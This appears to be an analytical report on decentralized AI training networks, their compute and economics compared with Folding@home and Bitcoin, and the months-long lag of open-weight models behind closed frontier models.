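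Prime Intellect blames its choice of starting model, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B also became unstable sooner than another model built on the same Qwen 2.5 base but trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Prime Intellect suspects that each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one harder. If so, a finished reasoning model is a poor starting point for further reinforcement learning on a decentralized network, even if it scores well.

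### Larger gains on Reliquary

A run by Reliquary, a Bittensor subnet that pays participants for generated tokens, is better evidence that strangers' machines can improve a model. From October 22 to November 2, 2026, Reliquary applied reinforcement learning to Teutonic-I, a 9-billion-parameter model that shares its name with the rebuilt Subnet 3. Answers came from 161 accounts, on hardware ranging from the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, to the B200. The training itself ran on a single server with eight data-center chips.

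With such a mixture, the nodes' models differ slightly from the trainer's because some nodes round the weights to fewer bits and others have an older copy. If the trainer learns from their tokens without a correction, it gradually drifts toward imitating the nodes. Known corrections need the probability that the node's model gave to each token, which a node could lie about to get paid.

Fanucci and El Hassani solve this by fixing the randomness in advance. A model normally draws its next token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. On Reliquary, a coordinator supplies a random number for every possible token at every position, and the node adds these numbers to the model's scores and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the node's model scores "seven" at 2.0 and "eight" at 1.9, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the node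 writes "eight". The trainer's slightly different scores might be 2.1 and 1.8, which give totals of 2.4 and 2.3. The trainer would have written "seven", so it trains on "seven" at that position and keeps the rest of the node's answer. The node earns nothing for the mismatched token, which gives it a reason to run the model accurately.

The trainer replaced 1.21% of tokens in this way, though this may not have been necessary. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model with an exaggerated mismatch, uncorrected training collapsed after 184 steps, while training with substitution was still stable at step 323. But with a realistic mismatch, uncorrected training did not collapse within 120 steps and earned slightly higher rewards than training with substitution.

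Teutonic-I improved on all eight benchmarks. Its score rose from 17.3% to 43.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, from 40.7% to 62.0% on LiveCodeBench, and from 73.3% to 91.2% on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond it rose only from 64.8% to 68.1%. Reliquary ran these tests itself, and some of the largest gains were on the kinds of task the model had been trained on. The results still contrast sharply with INTELLECT-2's. Before the run, Teutonic-I had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, so it had more left to gain from reinforcement learning.

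The results compare the model before and after the run, so they don't show whether the same training in one data center would have worked better. The trainer was the bottleneck. For most of the run, it spent 87% of its time computing updates and only 10% waiting for answers from volunteers, so more volunteers would hardly have made the run faster. A larger run would need a larger trainer, which someone would have to own or divide among several sites.

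### Hermes 4.3 and its centrally trained twin

The nodes that trained Hermes 4.3 computed and exchanged updates, as in the pre-training runs, rather than only generating text. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a run on Psyche, the company's training network, with 24 nodes in data centers connected over the open internet. The nodes sent compressed updates directly to one another using DisTrO, a Nous method, while a program on the Solana blockchain tracked the state of the run. The run started from Seed-OSS-36B-Base, a ByteDance model with 36 billion parameters.

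Psyche processed 144,000 tokens per second. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, half the average rate of Covenant-72B. Each node's share is more than a single H100 can usually deliver, so the nodes were probably servers with several chips. Nous says the updates traveled while the chips were computing, so communication added no time and the network was as fast as a centralized cluster. Decentralized training at that speed would save money only if the scattered chips were cheaper to use.

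Nous trained Hermes 4.3 twice from the same base model, first centrally by conventional means and then over the Psyche network. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the network-trained models. Nous reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of benchmarks, and it released the central version's weights and test answers so others can check.

The comparison is reasonable evidence that training over the internet did no serious harm in this case, but it doesn't show that a network trains better models than a cluster. The central version used the AdamW optimizer while the Psyche version used DisTrO, so the location of the machines wasn't the only difference. DisTrO might have suited this task, in which case it would probably have helped in a data center too. Each version was also trained only once, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. Nous also had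 a product to promote.

The comparison between the two versions of Hermes 4.3 is even weaker evidence about pre-training. Both versions got most of their abilities from ByteDance's base model, so they would have performed similarly even with a mediocre training method. Consilience, which Nous pre-trained from scratch on Psyche, scored poorly.

Nous says Hermes 4.3 nearly matches its earlier Hermes 4 70B, which has about twice as many parameters. The training run was twice as large as that of Hermes 4, which may have helped, but it is equally plausible that much of the improvement came from switching to a newer, better base model.

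Fine-tuning can also work with far smaller messages. In *SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026), each node nudges the model in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures the difference in loss. The node sends only that difference and the "seed" from which anyone can regenerate the direction, so messages are equally tiny for a model of any size. Kim, Lee and Lee tested this on models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters and with up to 128 participants. Each message carries little information, however, and they ran methods of this type for 5,000 steps, compared with 500 for ordinary gradient methods.

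### INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster

Prime Intellect went back to one data center for its next, larger model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work on 512 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, joined by 400 Gbps links. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model by the Chinese company Z.ai. That model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token.

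INTELLECT-3 showed a clearer gain. It scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, which Senghaas and colleagues put 8% above GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model. A small company can therefore improve on the original developer's post-training, at least on some tests. However, much of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning text consisted of answers generated by DeepSeek-R1, a third developer's model.

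Prime Intellect already had the software and contributors for a decentralized run, so its choice of a single cluster suggests that it found renting one worth the money. Two months on 512 H200s is about 740,000 chip-hours, or about $4.6 million at the $6.25 an hour that Cruz's figures imply for the newer B200. H200s probably cost less. A company that can raise that much avoids a good deal of trouble by renting one cluster. INTELLECT-3's weights take up 212 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them to nodes would take 48 minutes at the speed of the INTELLECT-2 run, but in principle only about 4 seconds over a 400 Gbps link. The programming tasks also needed more than 4,000 isolated environments at once to run the model's code. Prime Intellect had warned in *INTELLECT-2* that its safeguards on outside machines would not be enough for more complex code. Reliquary later used outside nodes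 to train on software and terminal tasks, so it can be done, but its model was less than a tenth the size of INTELLECT-3.

Epoch AI takes the success of INTELLECT-3 as a sign that larger decentralized runs will follow. The methods do carry over, since INTELLECT-3 also used answers generated with slightly outdated weights. But Prime Intellect's own work has moved in another direction. In blog posts from January to early June 2026, the company announced a platform for training agents, an evaluation service and a partnership with Nvidia on its open Nemotron models, but no new decentralized run. Intel Capital, which joined a $130 million investment in Prime Intellect, describes the business as a set of tools that AI companies can use to train and run their own models.

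Nous has kept more of its plans on Psyche. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced small experiments there to find the best mix of text for future foundation models. But the models it has released since Consilience mostly build on other developers' work. The release list in *Hermes Agent* describes one model, Hermes 4.3, as post-trained entirely on Psyche. It also includes a programming model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

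### What comes with a borrowed base

Starting from an existing open-weight model saves a great deal of time. Covenant-72B took at least 91 days to reach roughly the level of models from 2023 and 2024, while the Reliquary run took 11 days. By the 6× rule, Reliquary's 15.75 billion training tokens required about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 70 times less than INTELLECT-1, though that leaves out the compute for generating answers. A network that starts from a recent release is as far behind the frontier as that model, plus only the weeks or months of its own training.

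But further training can't begin until a developer releases a model, and it has to start from whichever version the developer publishes. A base model leaves more room for improvement than a finished one such as QwQ-32B, so further training would be less useful if a developer published only finished models, even though the weights were still open. If releases stopped, decentralized networks could keep using the last one, but they would fall further behind with every new frontier model. Whether companies will keep publishing weights is therefore a more pressing question for these projects than bandwidth.

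A model built on an existing base also inherits the choices of the base's developer. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (November 2026) presented a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous had trained further "to reinforce Western values" and tested on 803 prompts in seven categories. Because Nous had the weights, it could attempt this without asking Alibaba. It also had to know which tendencies to look for, since post-training corrects those that someone has thought to measure.

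The public gains less from such runs than the networks' announcements suggest. INTELLECT-2 got nearly all of its capabilities from QwQ-32B, which was free to download before INTELLECT-2's training began.

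## Folding@home and Bitcoin: how much compute a network could gather

To avoid depending on a company's base model, a network has to gather enough compute to pre-train its own. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that compute, not bandwidth, will limit how large decentralized runs can become.

Its case on bandwidth starts from INTELLECT-1, which relied on only two remedies, rare exchanges and 8-bit numbers. Rounding to 4 bits would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the values would cut it by another factor of four. The same connections could then carry a model eight times as large. Since compute grows with the square of a model's size, that means 64 times as much. Sending data while the chips are computing would allow a further factor of four:

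6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is close to the compute used to train GPT-4. But to finish in the same 42 days, the network would need 256 times as many chips, or about 29,000 H100s instead of 112.

The same calculation doesn't reach the frontier, since 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Larger runs would need faster connections or combinations of methods that nobody has tried at such a scale. The runs so far give mixed evidence about which limit comes first. Covenant-72B attracted fewer participants than its organizers had planned for, as expected from Epoch AI's argument. Pluralis had more applicants than places, partly because the limits on averaging restricted how many could join. The hardware needed to join, eight B200s for Covenant-72B and one graphics card for Pluralis-8B, probably explains much of the difference.

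### Folding@home's volunteers

Epoch AI describes Folding@home as the largest collaborative computing project to date. At its peak, the volunteers' machines performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that rate would give

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about as much as developers used for GPT-4 or Llama 3, and more than 40 times as much as for Covenant-72B.

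This assumes that a network could hold Folding@home's peak rate for more than three months and that training would run as smoothly as protein simulation, in which each machine works alone. The Pluralis-8B run is a better basis for estimating how many machines it would take. About 104 machines, many of them with gaming cards, performed 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days, or roughly 8.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per machine, including the time lost to communication. At this rate, matching Folding@home's peak would take about 28,000 machines, and matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 670,000. The real numbers would be higher, since networks tend to lose efficiency as they grow.

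Volunteer projects have attracted more participants. *GPT@home*, an article by Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized computing networks, reports that SETI@home had over 5 million volunteer computers searching radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. But SETI@home could use almost any home computer, while Pluralis needed much better machines and received requests from 612 internet addresses. A network the size of Folding@home at its peak would need 46 times as many machines, all running at once.

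Volunteers also need a reason to take part. Folding@home's users lent their computers to medical research, and the project peaked in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic made that research unusually urgent. An open-weight model is a weaker cause for most people, since they can download it whether or not they helped. A graphics card that draws 400 watts, running continuously for 100 days, would also use 960 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $144 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some people would pay that to support an open-weight model, but there is little evidence that tens of thousands would.

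CrowdGPT, a community project, is asking volunteers to train a much smaller model. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* has 658 million parameters, and the project released it with random weights, leaving all the training to participants. Until they do it, the model can't produce coherent text, so there is no performance to measure yet. (The model card also gives a size of 502 million in one place. The listed dimensions add up to 658 million, and the lower figure fits a vocabulary a third as large, so it is probably left over from an earlier design.)

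By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training Crowd-v1 would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one average machine from the Pluralis run could do in about a week. A single enthusiast could therefore supply the compute, but Crowd-v1 can still test whether volunteers join and whether the software can handle them.

### Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment

Bitcoin shows how much hardware strangers will buy if they expect to profit. Its miners run machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and they earn bitcoins when they guess correctly. Epoch AI estimated the value of this equipment from a statement by the mining company IREN that one exahash per second of capacity (a billion billion guesses per second) cost $30 million to build. The network was running at about 943 exahashes per second, so building it at that cost would take about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion.

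The same money would buy an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, such a site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the estimate for Grok 4. The money could instead buy equipment for 10,000 separate nodes, at $3 million per node. Epoch AI extrapolates a sixfold loss of efficiency for DiLoCo, so the network's effective compute would match the estimate for Grok 4.

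But miners can't simply switch their equipment to AI. IREN's $30 million consists of two parts:

- Mining machines: 1 million terahashes per second × $18.90 ≈ $18.9 million
- Buildings and power supply: 15 megawatts × $750,000 ≈ $11.3 million

Almost two-thirds of the money therefore goes to chips that can only guess at the puzzle. The buildings and power supply are more useful. Under these assumptions, the whole network draws about 14 gigawatts, many times what the AI site would need. A miner could fill a building with AI chips, but would then own an AI data center and could rent it to any company.

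Bitcoin's rules led strangers to invest tens of billions of dollars, and a training network might do the same if it paid as well. The network's job is harder because the value of a training update depends on what everyone else is doing, and checking it takes a system like Gauntlet. In Bitcoin, a correct guess is easy to check and is worth the same whoever makes it. Miners can also sell what they earn in a very large market.

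Bittensor's market is much smaller. BlockEden.xyz reports that when Covenant AI left, Bittensor's TAO token fell by 20% to 28%, a loss of $650 million to $900 million in market value. Those figures imply that all TAO in circulation had been worth about $3.2 billion, or roughly a ninth of the value of Bitcoin's mining equipment. Bittensor can pay participants only with newly issued tokens, which it has to divide among many projects besides training.

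### What idle chips could earn elsewhere

A network could also try to use AI chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock at the end of 2025 was equal to 15.7 million H100s, counting chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The largest data centers held about 300,000 each, or less than 2% of the total. If each chip worked at the average rate of those in INTELLECT-1, at least 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 390,000 chips, or 2.5% of the stock, could match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days.

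Epoch AI suggests that a significant share of these chips may be idle for long periods, but doubts that a network could use more than a fraction of them. This doubt is reasonable because Google and Amazon keep most of their own chips in their data centers and have little reason to help a rival train a model. Many idle periods may also be too short, since a new node in INTELLECT-1 needed 30 to 60 minutes just to download the current model. A company that stores customers' data may also not want strangers' software running on its machines.

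Above all, the owner of a good AI chip can rent it out. If each of Covenant-72B's 24.4 active nodes was a single server with eight B200s, worth $50 an hour by Cruz's figure, then over 91 days the owners gave up

24.4 × $50 × 24 × 91 ≈ $2.7 million

in rent. That is modest for a three-month run. But at the same cost per operation, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost $2.8 billion in rent, close to the value of all TAO in circulation. A network that wanted so many chips would probably also push the price up.

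The published figures don't show that a training network can regularly pay GPU owners more than the rental market does. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, outsiders could join INTELLECT-1 only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, at around $20 an hour, so they were donating money rather than spare capacity. Token payments can exceed rental income, but only while buyers are enthusiastic about the token.

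Hardware with few other uses is a more promising source. Cruz hopes to use older chips and cloud machines that the provider can reclaim, which rent at discounts of up to 90%. A network that tolerates machines leaving could use these, but a conventional training run would struggle to. Gaming cards are another possibility. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, argues that home devices have a lasting cost advantage because their owners have already paid for them and they need no cooling. The argument has some force for a card that would otherwise sit unused, but it leaves out the cost of electricity and the heat released into the home.

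Gaming cards may not stay free for long either. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* describes a FAR Labs network that would pay people to run finished models on their graphics cards. FAR Labs says 3 billion graphics processors sit idle worldwide, though many must be too small or too old to train large models. The network was still in closed testing when the article appeared, so its pay rates were unproven. But running finished models is an easier business to spread over home computers than training them, because customers pay for each answer and machines can handle many of the requests separately.

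### Did decentralized runs grow 20 times a year?

Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs grew 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs recently grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year. A thousandfold gap would close in five years, and a two-thousandfold gap would close in five and a half years, the catch-up time Epoch AI gives.

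Part of this growth comes from a very low starting point. Dividing the compute of the largest runs of 2024 and 2025 by 600,000 gives between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 at INTELLECT-1's average rate would complete in between 11 minutes and 2 hours. Researchers in 2020 were testing an idea and had no reason to use more compute. Going from one chip to a hundred is also far easier than going from a hundred thousand to ten million.

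The published runs have grown more slowly since INTELLECT-1. The table uses the 6× rule and compares each run with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Grok 4.

| Run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
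| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 700,000 |

For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 3.1 × 10²². The thousandfold gap in the third row is also somewhat understated, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If training compute at the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by March 2026 was about three times as big as Grok 4's, and the gap was closer to 3,000-fold.

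Between December 2024 and March 2026 the record grew eightfold. Over 15 months, that works out at

8^(12/15) ≈ 5.3 times a year

which is almost exactly the frontier's rate. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a 42-fold increase and a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Two record runs are enough to show that the old pace did not continue over those 15 months. They are very weak evidence about the next few years, because records come irregularly from a handful of small companies. If someone had announced a run ten times the size of Covenant-72B a month later, the same calculation would have given growth of 27 times a year. Extending the slower rate also gives absurd results, since with growth of 5.3 times a year against 5, a thousandfold gap would take more than a century to close.

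Epoch AI infers from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. At the faster trend of 20 times a year, that would take 1.3 to 2.8 years, less than the 3 to 6 years that Epoch AI says the current growth could last. Three to six years would fit growth of about 4 times a year, which is slower than the frontier's.

Catching up would require far more compute than either comparison suggests a network could gather. After five and a half years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over a thousand times what Epoch AI thinks Bitcoin's $30 billion could buy. Cheaper chips would make up only some of the difference. Epoch AI doesn't expect the trends to meet this decade, and its caution is better founded than the 20-fold growth rate.

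### The runs since March 2026

None of the later runs with a published size comes close to Covenant-72B. In May 2026, Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four nodes connected over the internet. As with Orion-100B, the parameter count doesn't show how much compute the network had gathered.

The largest promised jump was to a trillion parameters, on the rebuilt Subnet 3, and BlockEden.xyz expected that run in the second half of May. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I* instead describes a 10-billion-parameter model, probably the one that Reliquary later trained further. A 70-day competition that began on June 2 produced the model.

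Each participant in the competition took the best model so far, trained it alone and submitted the result as a challenger. This avoided the problem of slow connections, because participants didn't have to exchange updates during training. If the challenger predicted text measurably better, it became the new "king". According to TAO Daily's *teutonic is live*, the owner of the reigning king received all of the subnet's newly issued tokens. Dendrite Holdings counts 2,163 contests and 203 changes of king. The losing challengers, more than 90% of the total, added nothing to the final model, so most of the compute that participants paid for may have been wasted. Teutonic-I, with 10 billion parameters, would have had to train on about 8 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute.

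A network would have to complete a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, two years after INTELLECT-1, to return to growth of 20 times a year. That is 50 times the compute used for Covenant-72B and roughly the amount used for GPT-4. Renting the chips at the rate calculated for Covenant-72B would cost about $130 million, as much as Prime Intellect raised in the entire investment round that Intel Capital joined.

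## GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek: how far open-weight models trail today

Companies trained all the open-weight models near the frontier on conventional clusters, not decentralized networks. Most of these companies are Chinese, and not all own their chips. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, rents its computing power and prefers providers outside China, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

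Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in late November 2026. It is also the largest by parameter count, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. An earlier version, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Z.ai's best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from August. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent also publish the weights of at least some of their models.

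### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI measures the lag on its Capabilities Index for each calendar day. It takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
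| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 5, 2026 | 155.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, open-weight) | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 |

Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was better than GPT-5 but worse than Gemini 3 Pro. The frontier was therefore last at or below Kimi K2.6's level on November 17, 2025, which put the model 154 days, or about five months, behind at release.

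But the scores are uncertain, and Kimi K2.6's could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore recalculates all the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 met this threshold against GPT-5.2 Pro but not against Claude Opus 4.6, the last day would be February 4, 2026, and the lag only 75 days. In either case, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

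From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the lag averaged four months by the 5% rule. It would have averaged six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to score higher. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore a lenient estimate, and six is probably closer to what most people mean by catching up.

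For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points. The increase from three months to four may not reflect a real change, because four is well within the earlier interval and the earlier calculation averaged over score levels instead of days. The lag varied widely within that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

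### Results from other tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at carrying out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released that February. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

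Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. For open-weight models, the length doubles every 3.9 months in the same fit. At those rates, they would overtake closed models within a year, which is hard to believe and a good reason not to rely on the fit for forecasts.

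Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each "era". Matching the first reasoning model, o1-preview, took 8.5 months. For models that work as agents, writing code and using a computer, matching Claude Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months and matching GPT-5.2 took 6. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they count only three eras, and they chose both the tests and the model that began each era.

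| What the test measures | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| Length of task | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Work as an agent | 4.8 and 6 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Cyberattacks, 2025 models | 6–10 | AISI |
| Cyberattacks, mid-2026 models | 4–7 | AISI |
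| Cyberattacks, study by Lyptus Research | 5.7 | The Decoder |

The most recent measurements are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test in September 2026 and 6–7 months on a separate cyber index in October, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. AISI had warned that its own result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

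In September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the general ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, according to Mozilla. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, which slightly disadvantaged the Chinese models, so the new tests explain part of the 15-point increase, but probably not all of it.

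### Why the gap is probably longer than it looks

Benchmarks with public questions can make open-weight models look better than they are. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can easily raise its score by training on exercises that closely resemble the test. Closed companies can do this too, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

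Part of that difference may come from how evaluators run the models. To keep their test questions private, they often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. AISI wrote its own cyber tests and still found a lag of only 4 to 7 months, so private testing doesn't always double the gap.

The gap can also vary with the conditions of a single test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both could search the web and run code, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude 63.6. The Korean OhmyNews article *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports these scores. The difference would be large for a user who relies on the model's own knowledge but hardly noticeable for one who always lets it search.

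All these measurements start from a closed model's release date, but companies often have the model for months before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos was finished about 114 days before the company released Fable, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Including unreleased models in the frontier therefore adds nearly four months to the lag, though the correction should be somewhat smaller because open-weight developers also wait before releasing their models. For outsiders, the release date is what matters because they can't use a model before then.

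Many people also can't run the best open-weight models themselves. GLM-5.3 takes up at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026, in German). In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. In November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which people often run on their own machines, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, less than half Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

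### Why companies release weights

Publishing weights lets a company reach more users than its own computers can serve. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) argues that releasing the weights made practical sense because other companies could then run the model on their own machines.

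Chinese developers also used free weights to attract attention while charging for subscriptions and for access through their own servers, according to Xataka's Spanish article *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. OhmyNews reports that Tencent sells access to other developers' models, DeepSeek and GLM, alongside its own Hy4, and believes that Tencent wants to profit more from its cloud service and the WeChat app than from the models.

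These reasons weaken as a company succeeds. A well-known developer needs less advertising, and once it has enough chips to host its model itself, the other companies hosting it become competitors. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have other motives for publishing their models, but a company that gives away its best product can stop whenever charging for it looks more profitable.

### Closed again, and sometimes reopened

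Meta was for years the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, through its Llama series. The last major version, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. A year later Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's servers. In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. Mozilla reported the next month that a "major US lab" had recently returned to open weights, which fits Meta, though Mozilla didn't name the company.

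Alibaba changed direction even faster. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such promise for its top series. Three months later it introduced Qwen4-Max as a preview for paying subscribers and, according to OhmyNews, said nothing about releasing the weights. Alibaba's best model is now closed, though it still has smaller open-weight models.

Z.ai now releases its weights later and with more conditions. It introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held the weights back until August 28, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The new license requires a safety review from hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. In late November Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 for subscribers and promised to publish the weights after further safety work, without giving a date. Safety is the official reason, but Xataka suspects that Z.ai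 also wants to charge for a model that people already know. Both could be true, since a model that helps attackers is a real concern and a delay brings in subscriptions.

Customers who depend on open weights notice such delays first. Xataka cites the financial company Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. Revolut can keep using that version, but it can't move to GLM-5.4 without sending its work to Z.ai.

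### When releases slow down

A company that wants to publish a better model may be unable to train one. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power (roughly 750 H100s or more) from overseas data centers. Reuters' sources say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access, which could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late, partly because American companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers.

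A simple calculation shows what slower releases would do to the lag. If each new open-weight model arrives with the same lag and the next comes T months later, the average lag is

average lag = lag at release + T / 2

Going from 6 months between releases to 12 therefore adds 3 months to the average lag, so if the average is 6 months now, it would become 9. Tom's Hardware also gives 9 months as a possible future lag for the Chinese models but doesn't show how it arrived at the number.

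The effect would be smaller if another developer published a better model in between. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who believes that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

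### Networks as insurance

If companies stopped publishing weights, the last open-weight model would fall another month behind the frontier every month. That risk is the best argument for decentralized training networks while companies still give away much better models. A network that publishes its weights has no closed product to protect, and no single company can end the supply. On this view, the current runs are worth their cost even if few people use the results, because they keep the software and skills available in case someone needs them.

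Decentralized training would provide little insurance today. Covenant-72B, the largest network pre-training run so far, did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, whose chat version scores 113 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, released a month after Covenant-72B, scores 151.6. GPT-4 had already reached 126 in March 2023, three years before Covenant-72B appeared. The comparison is rough because it rests on seven tests, but it suggests that network-trained models are more than three years behind the frontier, compared with four to six months for the best open-weight models.

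The difference in compute is smaller than that suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 times as much as Covenant-72B. At the rental rate calculated for Covenant-72B, that much compute would cost about $33 million, which a well-funded network might raise. But Moonshot had better training text and methods than any network has yet shown. The Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, and no network has fully trained a model near that size. A network that matched Kimi K2.5 would still be behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone with a copy could keep using.

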